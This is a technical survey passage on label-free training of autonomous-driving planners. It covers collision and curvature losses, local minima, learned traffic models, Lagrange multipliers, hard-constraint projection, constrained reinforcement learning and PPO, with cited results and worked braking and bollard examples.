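The parking and overtaking planner that Kicki and colleagues described in March 2020 instead switches off the less important cost. Its network receives the start, the goal and a map of the free space, and outputs a path made of seven polynomial curves joined end to end, placing the six joints one after another. The output has no speeds or times, so the planner applies the bicycle model through curvature, the inverse of the turning radius. To follow a path of curvature $\kappa$, a car must steer at an angle whose tangent is $L\kappa$. The steering limit therefore limits curvature to 0.22 per metre, which is a minimum turning radius of about 4.5 metres.

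The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma_{\text{coll}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{coll}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{curv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{over}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{nbal}} + \sigma_{\text{len}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{len}}$$

where each $\sigma$ is a switch, equal to 0 or 1. The five terms are:

- The collision loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{coll}}$ checks five points on the car, its four corners and the middle of the rear axle, at 128 places along each curve. A point outside the free space costs its distance to the free space, multiplied by the spacing between neighbouring places on the path.
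- The curvature loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{curv}}$ adds up $\max(|\kappa| - \kappa_{\max},\, 0)$ at the same places.
- The overshoot loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{over}}$ penalises a last joint from which the car could not reach the goal without reversing, because it lies past the goal or points more than 90 degrees away from the goal's heading.
- The balance loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nbal}}$ penalises curves more than 1.5 times longer than the average, or shorter than the average by the same factor.
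- The length loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{len}}$ is the total length of the path.

The length loss applies only when the collision, curvature and overshoot losses are all zero, so shortening a colliding path does not reduce its loss. The same switch in the braking example would apply the comfort cost only while the car stays within 18 metres. Training would then settle close to 2.67 m/s², moving slightly back and forth across the limit. The collision loss is off in a first phase of training, so the network can learn to produce drivable curves that reach the goal before it has to avoid collisions.

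Kicki and colleagues generated overtaking, perpendicular parking and angled parking tasks, and kept those that a simple search could solve. The training tasks came from only 208 environments, and the 1,190 test tasks came from 60 environments not used in training. They compared the network with State Lattices, a search algorithm that combines precomputed pieces of path, and RRT*, which grows a tree of randomly sampled positions. Each search had 60 seconds per task.

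| Planner | Tasks solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 74.37% | 0.042 s |
| State Lattices | 85.63% | 0.56 s |
| RRT* | 47.82% | 10.98 s |

The network's paths were about as long as those from State Lattices. The network was much faster but failed on a quarter of the tasks, including some that a search could solve. It solved 90.53% of its training tasks, so a good part of its weakness was in adapting to new surroundings.

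The December 2020 follow-up used far more varied data, with 115,319 training tasks on maps from laser scans of real streets and from CARLA. Kicki and colleagues tested it on 8,128 tasks from a separate map and gave every planner 50 milliseconds. The network solved 92.24%, against about 84% for the three best search algorithms, even though their task was easier in that their paths could change steering angle instantly. But the short time limit favoured the network, and its lead over some of the search algorithms disappeared once they had more than a second. The 92% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 74%, because the maps, the collision loss and the definition of reaching the goal all changed.

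In the follow-up, a term that penalises changes in curvature reduced the average amount of turning from 0.86 to 0.78 radians, but the success rate fell from 92.53% to 92.24%. That term, too, applied only to feasible paths. However, the same weights produce all paths, so adjusting them to smooth one path can still affect another.

### Flat regions, local minima and yes-or-no rules

Gradient descent needs a slope, but the first planner's collision loss is zero everywhere in free space, so a path that clears a wall by a millimetre has the same loss as one that clears it by a metre. It also checks only the car's corners and axle, so the corner of a wall could cut into the side of the car without increasing the loss. To catch such collisions, the follow-up checks points all around the car, at most 20 centimetres apart.

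A cost that never quite reaches zero provides a slope everywhere. Chiu (2022), in *Designing a Recurrent Neural Network to Learn a Motion Planner*, charges $e^{5-d}$ for an obstacle $d$ metres away, and trains a small network on randomly generated scenes without labels. *Stereo-Planner* (2026) trains a drone planner with a similar exponential cost. The drawback is that such a cost keeps pushing when the vehicle is already safe. Chiu multiplies the obstacle cost by 100 and the distance from the lane centre, in metres, by 15. For a car beside an obstacle on the lane centre, these two terms balance only when

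$$100\,e^{5-d} = 15, \qquad d \approx 6.9\ \text{metres}$$

which is about two lane widths. A separate cost for approaching the road boundary limits how far the car actually moves.

Local minima are a harder problem, because the gradient can lead away from the better plan. Suppose a car is heading for a bollard and must pass at least 2 metres to either side. Let $y$ be its sideways offset from the bollard, with a cost of $(2 - |y|)^2$ when $|y| < 2$. If the plan starts at $y = 0.3$, gradient descent moves it to $y = 2$. But if that side is the oncoming lane, with a fixed cost of 1, the better plan is at $y = -2$, where the total cost is zero. Gradient descent doesn't reach that plan because it would have to pass through $y = 0$, where the bollard cost alone rises to 4.

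Training on many scenes helps, because the network can learn from other bollards which side is usually right, but it can't remove the problem entirely. If a network's output changes smoothly with its input, and it passes some bollards on the left and others on the right, then for some bollards in between it will plan a path straight into the bollard.

Chiu suggests adding some human examples to help the network find satisfactory minima. Without such examples, a network optimised on a single scene, with the car nearly at right angles to the road, learned to reverse before driving on. Chiu attributes this to multiplying each cost by its time step, which gives early costs less weight. The evidence is a handful of illustrated scenes with static obstacles, and Chiu reports no success rates.

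Yes-or-no rules have no useful gradient. The output of a collision check that returns 0 or 1 doesn't change when the car moves a centimetre, except at the point of contact. Reinforcement learning can use such a check directly, but a planner trained by differentiation needs a substitute. Kicki and colleagues' second planner multiplies a yes-or-no check by the car's distance from the reference path, which provides a gradient and also determines which side of the obstacle the car passes.

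*Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation* (Nachkov, Zaech and colleagues, 2025) uses Waymax, a simulator with differentiable vehicle motion but yes-or-no checks for collisions and leaving the road. Because such checks give no useful gradient, a small classifier was trained to predict the probability of each event, and its gradient adjusted the car's planned actions during the drive. This adjustment reduced the share of scenarios with a collision from 13.80% to 13.46%. Imagining four possible futures and favouring the better ones reduced it to 6.18%, or 5.05% with the gradient as well.

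The gradient was far more effective when the cost was distance from the recorded human trajectory, reducing the average error from 2.98 metres to 0.46. The simulator and starting policy were the same, which suggests that the weak part was the substitute for the yes-or-no checks. Differentiable rollouts can be used for imitation as well as label-free training. The starting policy had also learned from human driving, and INSAIT's *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation* (2025) describes training such a policy by differentiating through Waymax and comparing each resulting state with the expert's.

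Replacing a step with a very steep curve doesn't necessarily help. The function $1/(1+e^{-x/0.01})$ has a slope of 25 at $x = 0$ and less than 0.005 at $x = 0.1$. If training estimates the gradient from a few random samples, all of the samples may miss the steep part and give slopes close to zero. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) warns that the spread of the samples cannot reveal this error, and that simulator gradients can make training worse when the outcome changes abruptly or chaotically.

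*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in simple test problems. But the effect seemed to matter little on standard robot control tasks, where reducing the noise in the gradient at each time step was enough for strong results. Driving may be different, because a collision is the kind of abrupt change that causes the error.

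### Learning a model of the traffic

The bicycle model covers only the planner's own car, and no simple formula describes how other drivers brake, merge and respond. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, trained a neural network to predict traffic and then differentiated through it. Their data contained 5,596 car trajectories from 45 minutes of camera recordings of a Californian motorway. The network takes recent top-down images of a car's surroundings, the car's position and speed, an action, and a random input that represents what the other drivers might do. It predicts the next image and the car's next position and speed.

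Henaff and colleagues then froze the traffic model and trained a policy inside it. The policy chose an action, the model predicted the result, and this repeated for a number of steps. The objective was the sum over those steps of

$$C = C_{\text{proximity}} + 0.2\,C_{\text{lane}}$$

which penalises being close to other cars and overlapping lane markings.

The policy trained on this cost alone never reached the end of the road segment, while a car that held its speed and direction did so 16.2% of the time. Yet the policy's predicted cost under the traffic model was 0.05, lower than the 0.13 for the policy that eventually worked. The model was trained only on ordinary driving, so its predictions for unusual actions were arbitrary. Some of these predictions happened to show an empty road, and gradient descent led the policy to the actions that produced them.

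The remedy was a second cost for the traffic model's uncertainty. Henaff and colleagues ran the model several times, each time with a different random set of its internal units switched off, and measured how much the predictions disagreed:

$$U = \sum_{j} \text{Var}\big(f_{\theta_1}(s,a,z)_j,\ \dots,\ f_{\theta_K}(s,a,z)_j\big)$$

Here $f_{\theta_k}$ is the model with the $k$-th set of units switched off, $z$ is the random input, and $j$ runs over the predicted numbers. The versions make similar predictions in familiar situations but diverge in unfamiliar ones. This disagreement is differentiable, so the policy could train on $C + 0.5\,U$. Success rose to 74.8% with the best version of the traffic model. A policy that imitated single human actions reached 7.3%, and one trained through the model to match whole human trajectories reached 63.7%.

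This is good evidence that a policy trained without target trajectories can beat imitation on the same recordings. The method still relied on human driving, because the traffic model learned from it and the uncertainty cost kept the policy near situations human drivers had encountered. The other cars in the test replayed their recorded movements without reacting, which probably made the test harder.

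The objective also let the policy lower its cost by slowing down, because the proximity cost requires more room at higher speeds and no term rewards progress. In some runs the policy slowed excessively and sped up only when another car came close. Henaff and colleagues left the cost function unchanged but blocked the part of the gradient that trained the policy to slow down.

One known hazard is that a policy can exploit errors in a learned model. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns of policies whose actions look optimal in the model but fail in the real environment.

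### Adding rule costs to imitation

Differentiable costs can also supplement human examples. Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explain While Planning*, began with Diffusion Planner, which turns random noise into a trajectory and learns to do so by reconstructing recorded driving. They then trained a small set of additional weights on

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + 0.004\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,\tilde{J}_i$$

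and called the result the Rule-Aligned Diffusion Planner (RADP). The six rule costs $\tilde{J}_i$ cover collisions (with weight 2.5), progress (1.5), lane boundaries, speed limits and comfort (0.8 each), and the physical limits of the car (0.5). Each is divided by a running average of its own size, so that units don't decide which rule dominates.

Each cost starts from a violation $z$, which is positive when the plan breaks the rule, and applies a smooth approximation of $\max(0, z/\sigma)^2$, where $\sigma$ sets the scale. For collisions, $z$ is the required distance minus the actual one. The required distance in metres is

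$$d_{\text{safe}} = 0.5 + 0.8c + \frac{c^2}{2 \times 4}$$

where $c$ is the speed in m/s at which the gap is closing. A car closing on another at 5 m/s needs 7.6 metres. The cost therefore has a slope well before contact, unlike a yes-or-no collision check.

Ye and colleagues tested the planner on nuPlan with reactive traffic. All figures in the table are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Test set | Planner | Score | Collision | TTC | Progress |
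|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| val14 | Diffusion Planner | 82.70 | 92.98 | 87.84 | 96.60 |
| val14 | RADP | 81.37 | 94.01 | 89.53 | 94.90 |
| test14-random | Diffusion Planner | 82.82 | 94.06 | 89.66 | 97.70 |
| test14-random | RADP | 84.48 | 96.36 | 91.95 | 96.93 |
| test14-hard | Diffusion Planner | 68.94 | 86.95 | 79.78 | 92.65 |
| test14-hard | Extra training, no rules | 69.20 | 88.42 | 81.62 | 90.44 |
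| test14-hard | RADP | 70.62 | 92.10 | 83.46 | 90.07 |

RADP scored better on collisions and time-to-collision in all three sets, and worse on progress. The version with extra training but no rules helps to show which changes came from the rules. On the hard set, the collision score rose by 5.15 points, 3.68 of which came from the rules. Progress fell by 2.58 points, but 2.21 of those were lost even without the rules, so the rules probably didn't cause most of the drop.

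The overall benefit is small and less consistent. The total score fell on val14, and it fell on two of the three sets when the other cars replayed their recordings instead of reacting. The reported results come from a single random training seed, so differences of about a point may be partly due to chance.

The rules are not entirely free of labels either, because the progress rule takes its target from the end of the human trajectory whenever that is available. Performance also depends heavily on the balance between the costs. When Ye and colleagues left out the division by running averages, the score on the hard set dropped to 67.78, below the version with no rules. They acknowledge as a limitation that the weights $w_i$ stay the same in every scene, so the planner cannot give a rule higher priority where it matters more.

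## Enforcing constraints with multipliers and projection

In the braking example, a squared penalty left the car 0.57 metres past its 18-metre limit, because the penalty's slope faded near the limit. A Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$, replaces the fading slope with a constant one and lets training find the right size for it. With the comfort weight $w = 1$, the problem is to minimise $a^2$ subject to $12 - 4.5a \le 0$, and the Lagrangian is

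$$L(a, \lambda) = a^2 + \lambda\,(12 - 4.5a), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

For a given $\lambda$, the derivative $2a - 4.5\lambda$ is zero at $a = 2.25\lambda$. The car travels exactly 18 metres when $a = 12/4.5 = 2.67$ m/s², so the multiplier must be $2.67/2.25 = 1.19$. With this multiplier, the car no longer overshoots, and the comfort term keeps its full weight.

### A price that training adjusts

The multiplier is the rate at which the best possible comfort cost falls as the limit moves out. Moving the limit out by 10 centimetres would lower that cost from 7.11 to 6.99, so the multiplier is about 1.2 units of comfort cost per metre. If the limit were 31 metres, the car could hold its speed and the multiplier would be zero. *Dual Stress* (2026) describes a monitor that uses multipliers while a simulated small-scale car drives. At every control step, it adds up the multipliers from the car's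 own planning calculation to indicate how strongly the constraints are restricting the plan.

Nobody has to know the value 1.19 in advance. Primal-dual training starts with the multiplier at zero and repeats three steps:

1. Update the network's weights to lower the Lagrangian, with the multiplier held fixed.
2. Measure the violation $g$, which here is $12 - 4.5a$.
3. Update the multiplier with $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

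Suppose the first step finds the best braking for the current multiplier each time, and $\eta$ is 0.05. The car begins 12 metres over the limit, so the multiplier rises to 0.6 and the braking to 1.35 m/s². The excess then falls to 5.9 metres, 2.9 and 1.4, roughly halving each round. If the multiplier gets too high, the car stays well short of 18 metres, $g$ turns negative and the multiplier drops. If $\eta$ is too large, the multiplier doesn't settle. With $\eta = 0.25$, the braking ends up alternating between about 1.8 and 3.5 m/s².

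A fixed penalty can also be exact if it isn't squared. The penalty $c\,\max(0,\ 12 - 4.5a)$ has a constant slope up to the limit, so any $c$ above 1.19 gives braking of 2.67 m/s². But the designer must pick a weight that exceeds the optimal multiplier in every scene, and the multiplier is larger in harder scenes. With a limit of 16 metres, for example, it is 1.38.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against the cruder habit of adding the constraint function itself to the loss with a fixed weight. They exempt penalties on violations, such as the two above. In one experiment, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of 20 fixed weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, brought the average within a percentage point of 70%. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier, 15 did. A poor step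 size makes training slow or unstable but, unlike a poor weight, doesn't change the problem being solved.

For some problems, no fixed weight gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some level. The weighted sum $\cos x + c \sin x$ is lowest at an end of the range for every $c$, but the constrained minimum lies between the ends. Plain primal-dual updates also fail to converge on this problem unless they include extra damping.

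### When the constraints conflict

Suppose the car in the example can brake at no more than 2 m/s². It will then travel at least 21 metres, so the violation never falls below 3 metres and the multiplier grows without limit. Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating such growth as a sign that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy.

*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) studies a conflict of this kind. A simulated car drives round a track, and a pedestrian sometimes steps out a short distance ahead. The car must brake at least a minimum amount for the pedestrian while staying within a limit on total acceleration. The method keeps the penalty strength for pedestrian safety constant and shrinks the one for acceleration as training proceeds. For convex problems, the paper proves that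 this satisfies the constraint with the constant penalty exactly whenever possible, and then minimizes the violation of the other.

The expert that the network imitated hit the pedestrian in 18% of cases. The network hit the pedestrian in 31% of cases when trained with only the acceleration limit, in 14% with both constraints at equal strength, and in none with pedestrian safety ranked first. This is a toy experiment in imitation learning, but it is relevant to rulebooks because it shows that a priority ordering can work inside gradient-based training, at least for two constraints.

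### One price per scene

A network plans for many thousands of scenes, and the right multiplier differs between them. The car with the 18-metre limit has to brake, but in a second scene, with a limit of 30 metres, it needs no braking. If both scenes share one multiplier, the best braking is $2.25\lambda$ in both. At 1.33 m/s², the car overshoots the limit by 6 metres in the first scene and stops 6 metres short of it in the second. The average violation is then zero, so the constraint would count as satisfied in training.

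Park and Van Hentenryck (2022), in *Self-Supervised Primal-Dual Learning for Constrained Optimization*, avoid this by training a second network that outputs the multipliers for each problem separately. The first network, which outputs the solution $y$, trains on

$$f(y) + \mu^\top g(y) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_j \max(g_j(y),\,0)^2$$

where $f$ is the cost to minimise, $g$ lists the constraint functions and $\mu$ the multipliers. The last term is an ordinary squared penalty, which steadies the training. After a number of such updates, the solution network is frozen, and the multiplier network trains to output $\max(\mu + \rho\,g(y),\,0)$, using its own previous output for $\mu$. This target is lower than before when a constraint has slack. The strength $\rho$ increases whenever the worst violation has not shrunk enough since the last round.

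Park and Van Hentenryck tested their method on abstract optimisation problems and power grids, not on driving. On one set of problems with 100 variables and 100 constraints, its solutions differed from the optimal cost by 0.18% on average, and the largest inequality violation averaged 0.001. With fixed penalties, these figures were 0.68% and 0.030. DC3, which corrects the network's output afterwards, left no violations, but its solutions differed from the optimal cost by 6.2%. The method's largest saving came from not needing labels. For another kind of problem, the supervised methods needed 10,000 solved training examples, which took about 715 hours of computing time to produce.

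### Learned multipliers in a driving planner

The planner by Huang and colleagues applies multipliers to driving. Its network reads a map, the current states of the car and the road users around it, and a target waypoint or several for each of them. It outputs accelerations and steering angles, and the bicycle model turns these into trajectories. For the lane boundary, the violation at time $t$ is

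$$g_t = |d_t| - \left(\frac{w_t}{2} - \epsilon\right)$$

where $d_t$ is the distance from the lane centre, $w_t$ the lane width and $\epsilon$ a safety margin. The three penalties are

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{lane}} &= \lambda \sum_t \log\!\big(1 + e^{\beta g_t}\big) \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{coll}} &= \sum_{i,t} \max\big(0,\ r_{\text{safe}} - D_{i,t}\big)^2 \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{speed}} &= \sum_t \max\big(0,\ v_t - v_{\max}\big)^2
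\end{aligned}$$

where $D_{i,t}$ is the distance to road user $i$, with both treated as points, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the lane penalty rises. The lane penalty uses a function called softplus, a smooth version of $\max(0, \beta g)$. Further terms penalise abrupt changes in the controls and distance from the target waypoints.

Huang and colleagues trained and tested their planner on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long, which gave 28,130 training samples and 6,019 test samples. The target waypoints came from SparseDrive, an existing end-to-end driving model. On the test samples, the new planner's trajectories had 11 collisions, compared with 49 for SparseDrive's, and 3 boundary violations, compared with 17.

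That is a large reduction, but it is not clear how much the multipliers contributed. The results with and without them are compared only in an illustration of one scene, and the totals include no version with fixed penalties. The results also do not report progress or distance from the waypoints, so a reader cannot tell how much the extra safety worsened either. Boundary violations are counted only at the points of the trajectory, so the side of the car can be outside the lane without being counted.

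The multiplier update has a flaw as printed. Softplus is positive even when the car is well inside its lane. With $\beta = 4$, for instance, it is 0.69 at the limit, 0.13 half a metre inside, and still above zero at the lane centre. The update uses this value in place of the violation itself:

$$\log\lambda \leftarrow \log\lambda + \eta\,\lambda\,\log\!\big(1 + e^{\beta g}\big)$$

The update adds only positive amounts, so the multiplier can only rise. The printed procedure applies the same rule to every constraint. In an older method by Fioretto and colleagues, described by Park and Van Hentenryck, the multipliers also never fall, but they stop rising once the violations are gone. Here they keep rising, so the final balance between lane keeping and the other terms depends partly on how long training lasts. The lane term therefore behaves more like a penalty on a rising schedule than like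 a multiplier that adjusts to the constraint. Using $g$ itself in the update would fix this.

Human driving may also influence the planner through SparseDrive's waypoints. The planner needs these waypoints on the road as well as in training, because they tell it where to go.

Huang and colleagues' method enforces safety constraints softly, as they say in one place, though they also write of "enforcing hard safety constraints". Penalties and multipliers act only on the network's weights during training. In a new scene the network outputs a trajectory once, and no later step checks or corrects it, so violations remain possible, as the 11 collisions show. Ramirez and colleagues note that in constrained training generally, satisfying a constraint on the training data does not guarantee satisfying it on new data. Huang and colleagues also tested their planner in open loop and leave closed-loop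 validation to future work.

### Projecting the output onto allowed trajectories

Before the car uses a plan from the network, projection moves it to a nearby trajectory that satisfies the constraints. *Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026) uses this method for a car crossing a 40 by 20 metre area with eight random obstacles. The network outputs a list of waypoints. The constraints limit the spacing between waypoints and the curvature of the path, and they require three circles covering the car to stay clear of the obstacles.

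Each constraint $g(p) \le 0$ on the waypoints $p$ becomes an equation through an extra variable $s$, called a slack:

$$h(p, s) = g(p) + s^2 = 0$$

Since $s^2$ cannot be negative, any solution satisfies the original constraint. The network outputs the slacks along with the waypoints, and Newton's method then corrects both together:

$$y_{k+1} = y_k - J^\top (J J^\top)^{-1} h(y_k)$$

where $y$ contains the waypoints and slacks, and $J$ lists how quickly each equation changes with each of them. This is the smallest correction that would solve the equations if they were straight lines. Real constraints are curved, so the planner repeats the step up to 50 times.

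In the braking example, if the network outputs $a = 2$ and $s = 0$, then $h = 12 - 9 = 3$. Each extra m/s² of braking lowers $h$ by 4.5, so one step moves the braking to 2.67. If the network outputs $a = 3$, the plan already satisfies the limit with 1.5 metres to spare. But if $s = 0$, then $h = -1.5$, and the projection needlessly weakens the braking to 2.67. If $s = 1.22$, then $h$ is zero and the plan stays as it is. The network therefore has to learn good slacks before the projection is useful.

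Training has two stages for this reason. In the first, the projection is off, and the network trains on penalties for constraint violations, a loss for learning the slacks, and a guidance field. Dijkstra's algorithm, a shortest-path search, finds a route through each training scene, and the field assigns low values near that route and high values inside obstacles. In the second stage, the projection is on, and gradients pass back through it to the network's weights. The loss also penalises large corrections, so the network learns to output plans that need little repair. The method uses no human driving data, although the search provides a rough route for every training scene.

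Wang and colleagues tested it on 20,000 new scenes. Success meant arriving within a metre of the goal without a collision. The learned planners ran on a Jetson Orin NX, a small embedded computer, and the others on a desktop processor.

| Planner | Success | Time per path |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid A*, a search over drivable paths | 98.80% | 12.34 s |
| Informed RRT*, a search by random sampling | 86.26% | 9.49 s |
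| NMPC, numerical optimisation in each scene | 82.35% | 1.53 s |
| Imitation of Hybrid A* | 12.40% | 0.0014 s |
| Imitation with penalties | 54.30% | 0.0014 s |
| No demonstrations, penalties only | 55.22% | 0.0014 s |
| No demonstrations, with projection | 88.75% | 0.094 s |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence for projection, which added 33 percentage points to much the same network. The planner trained with penalties and no expert demonstrations did about as well as the one that imitated an expert. The speed advantage over the searches is less certain, because faster implementations of them exist. The search code came from a Python collection of robotics algorithms, according to a later paper by Wang and colleagues that reports the same search results.

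The planner still failed in about one scene in nine, though Hybrid A* found a solution for most of those scenes. Increasing the number of correction steps from 20 to 100 raised the success rate only from 87.01% to 89.84%. A path could also count as a success while exceeding the curvature limit, and projected paths scored slightly worse than unprojected ones on meeting that limit (0.9885 against 0.9976 out of 1). When a controller drove the planned paths in CARLA for 2,000 of the scenes, 80.40% succeeded, compared with 94.65% for Hybrid A*.

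Projection did not remove the need to tune weights either. With a penalty weight of 1.2, the first stage reached 55.22% success. With a weight of 1.5, success fell to zero because the network learned to stay away from the obstacles and stopped about 19 metres from the goal. Replacing the guidance field with plain distance to the goal also gave zero success.

In June, Wang, Fang and Zhang (2026) revised the method in *DiffSlack*. The new projection changes the slacks more readily than the waypoints, and success rose to 93.80%. With the same network and guidance field, DC3 reached 86.44% and ENFORCE, another projection method, reached 84.05%. A full-size SUV drove eight of the planned paths around physical obstacles with an average sideways error of 4.6 centimetres.

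Wang and colleagues analyse two of the remaining failures. In one, the network's path clipped an obstacle, and moving the path clear bent and stretched it so much that it broke the curvature and spacing limits. In the other, the network chose a route that was blocked by a cluster of obstacles. Small corrections cannot move a path to the other side of an obstacle, so the projection ended with the path still in collision. This is the same kind of local minimum as in the bollard example, but it occurs at driving time. A car could at least detect such a failure, because the equations remain unsolved, and switch to a fallback such as stopping. All the obstacles in these tests stood still. In traffic, the safety of a projected path also depends on how accurately the movements of other road users are predicted.

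### Limits on average cost

Multipliers also work in reinforcement learning, including with yes-or-no checks. Constrained reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward $J_R$ of a policy $\pi$ while limiting its expected cost $J_C$:

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

After the planner drives many episodes, the training program averages their costs and raises the multiplier if the average exceeds the limit $d$, or lowers it otherwise. *CRLLK* (2025) applies this to lane keeping, with learned multipliers for the average distance from the lane centre and for collisions.

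*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) sets each limit as a rate, such as a violation in at most 1% of trajectories, which a designer can understand and defend more easily than a weight. The training method samples a group of trajectories for the same scene and scores each one relative to the group, by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. Girgis and colleagues found that if the program adds the reward and the multiplied costs before dividing by the spread of the total, each multiplier affects every term. Once one cost dominates the total, raising its multiplier hardly strengthens it and mostly shrinks the other terms. They instead standardise the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers, and report better compliance in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task.

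A planner could satisfy a limit on average cost despite a few terrible drives if enough of its other drives were clean. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its average cost of 10 satisfies a limit of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the limit. The multiplier responds only to the average, so its update is the same as for a policy with a cost of 10 in every episode. *SteinGate* (2026) raises the same objection and replaces the expected cost with measures that give more weight to costly episodes.

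Tetteh and Fleming measured the problem on simulated robots that navigate around hazards. Across five standard algorithms and three tasks, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average over all episodes, so the figures partly reflect a failure of multipliers to enforce the average limit. An algorithm called CPO showed most clearly how an acceptable average can hide bad episodes. Its average cost of 19 was within the limit of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also earned about a ninth of the reward of the best policies.

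Targeting the worst episodes directly failed on the navigation tasks with dense hazards, where four kinds of stricter constraint drove the reward towards zero before the worst tenth of episodes came within the limit. On two simulated running tasks, several methods met the limit in the worst tenth without sacrificing reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference lies in how often a policy can be both safe and successful in the same episode. Whether driving is more like the navigation tasks or the running tasks probably depends on the traffic.

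Other methods treat each situation separately. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a multiplier that depends on the current state, so that the penalty for violating a constraint can be higher at a busy junction than on an empty road. It also describes a safety layer that replaces a risky action with the closest one that is safe according to a learned cost estimate. Both depend on estimates that may be wrong in the rare situations where accuracy matters most.

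Costs cannot be negative, so limiting their average to zero would in theory rule out violations in practically every drive. But training has to estimate that average from a finite number of drives, so it can miss rare violations. A planner that crashes on average once in 1,000 drives has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 drives without a crash.

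## Reinforcement learning in simulation from designed rewards

Reinforcement learning can use yes-or-no checks directly, without the smooth substitutes that differentiation needs. The network outputs a probability for each possible action, the car samples an action from these probabilities, and a simulator computes the outcome and the reward. Training then raises the probability of the actions that turned out well.

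### The policy gradient

The rule for changing the weights is called the policy gradient. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write it as

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\hat{A}_t\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the network gave to the action $a_t$ in the state $s_t$, and its gradient is the change in the weights that would make this action more likely. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ measures how much better the action turned out than expected. The formula multiplies the gradient by the advantage and averages over many steps of driving, so an action becomes more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse.

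Suppose a single weight $\theta$ determines whether the car behind the parked van passes or waits, and the probability of passing is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$, the car passes half the time. If passing earns a return of 8 and waiting earns 4, the expected return is 6 and the advantages are $+2$ and $-2$. The slope of $\log p$ is $1-p = 0.5$, and the slope of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p = -0.5$. Passing therefore contributes $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ to the gradient and waiting contributes $-0.5 \times -2 = 1$, so both raise $\theta$. With a step size of 0.4, the probability of passing goes from 0.5 to 0.6.

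This calculation differentiates only the network's own probabilities. The returns of 8 and 4 are plain numbers, so they can come from yes-or-no checks, and the simulator doesn't have to be differentiable. Although a single drive either ends in a crash or doesn't, the chance of a crash changes smoothly with the network's weights, and so does the average return. Random actions can also help with local minima. In the bollard example, a car that steers at random will sometimes end up on the better side and collect the higher reward, while gradient descent on the planned path could never cross the middle.

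The drawback is noise. A return depends on everything that happens afterwards, including other drivers' behaviour and the car's later random choices, so training needs millions of steps to tell good actions from lucky ones. To reduce the noise, most methods also train a value function $V(s)$, which predicts the return from each state. The simplest estimate of the advantage is then

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

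If the predicted return was 50 before the action and 52 after it, the car collected 1 point in between, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the estimate is $1 + 51.48 - 50 = 2.48$. The action went better than expected, and training can use this estimate before the drive ends.

### What PPO adds

The policy gradient is only accurate for the policy that collected the data. After one update the policy has changed, so strictly the computer should discard the data and drive again, which is wasteful. But repeated updates on the same data often change the policy so much that its performance collapses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced, makes several updates safe by limiting what each batch of data can achieve. It divides the new probability of each action by the old one to get a ratio $\rho_t$, and maximises

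$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

where clipping replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that had a probability of 0.5 and a positive advantage improves the objective until its probability reaches 0.6. Beyond that, the objective is flat and there is nothing more to gain from this batch. The minimum keeps the slope when an update has gone the wrong way. If a bad action has become more likely, for instance, training can still correct it.

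Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping. Without it, the average was $-0.39$, mainly because of a very low score on one task. Replacing the clipping with a penalty for changing the policy gave 0.74 at best. Most driving planners trained on rewards since then, including CaRL, use PPO.

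### CaRL and its reward

Jaeger and colleagues' CaRL receives a top-down image of its surroundings, drawn from the simulator's own data, and a small network chooses the car's action. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t = RC_t \times \prod p_t - T$$

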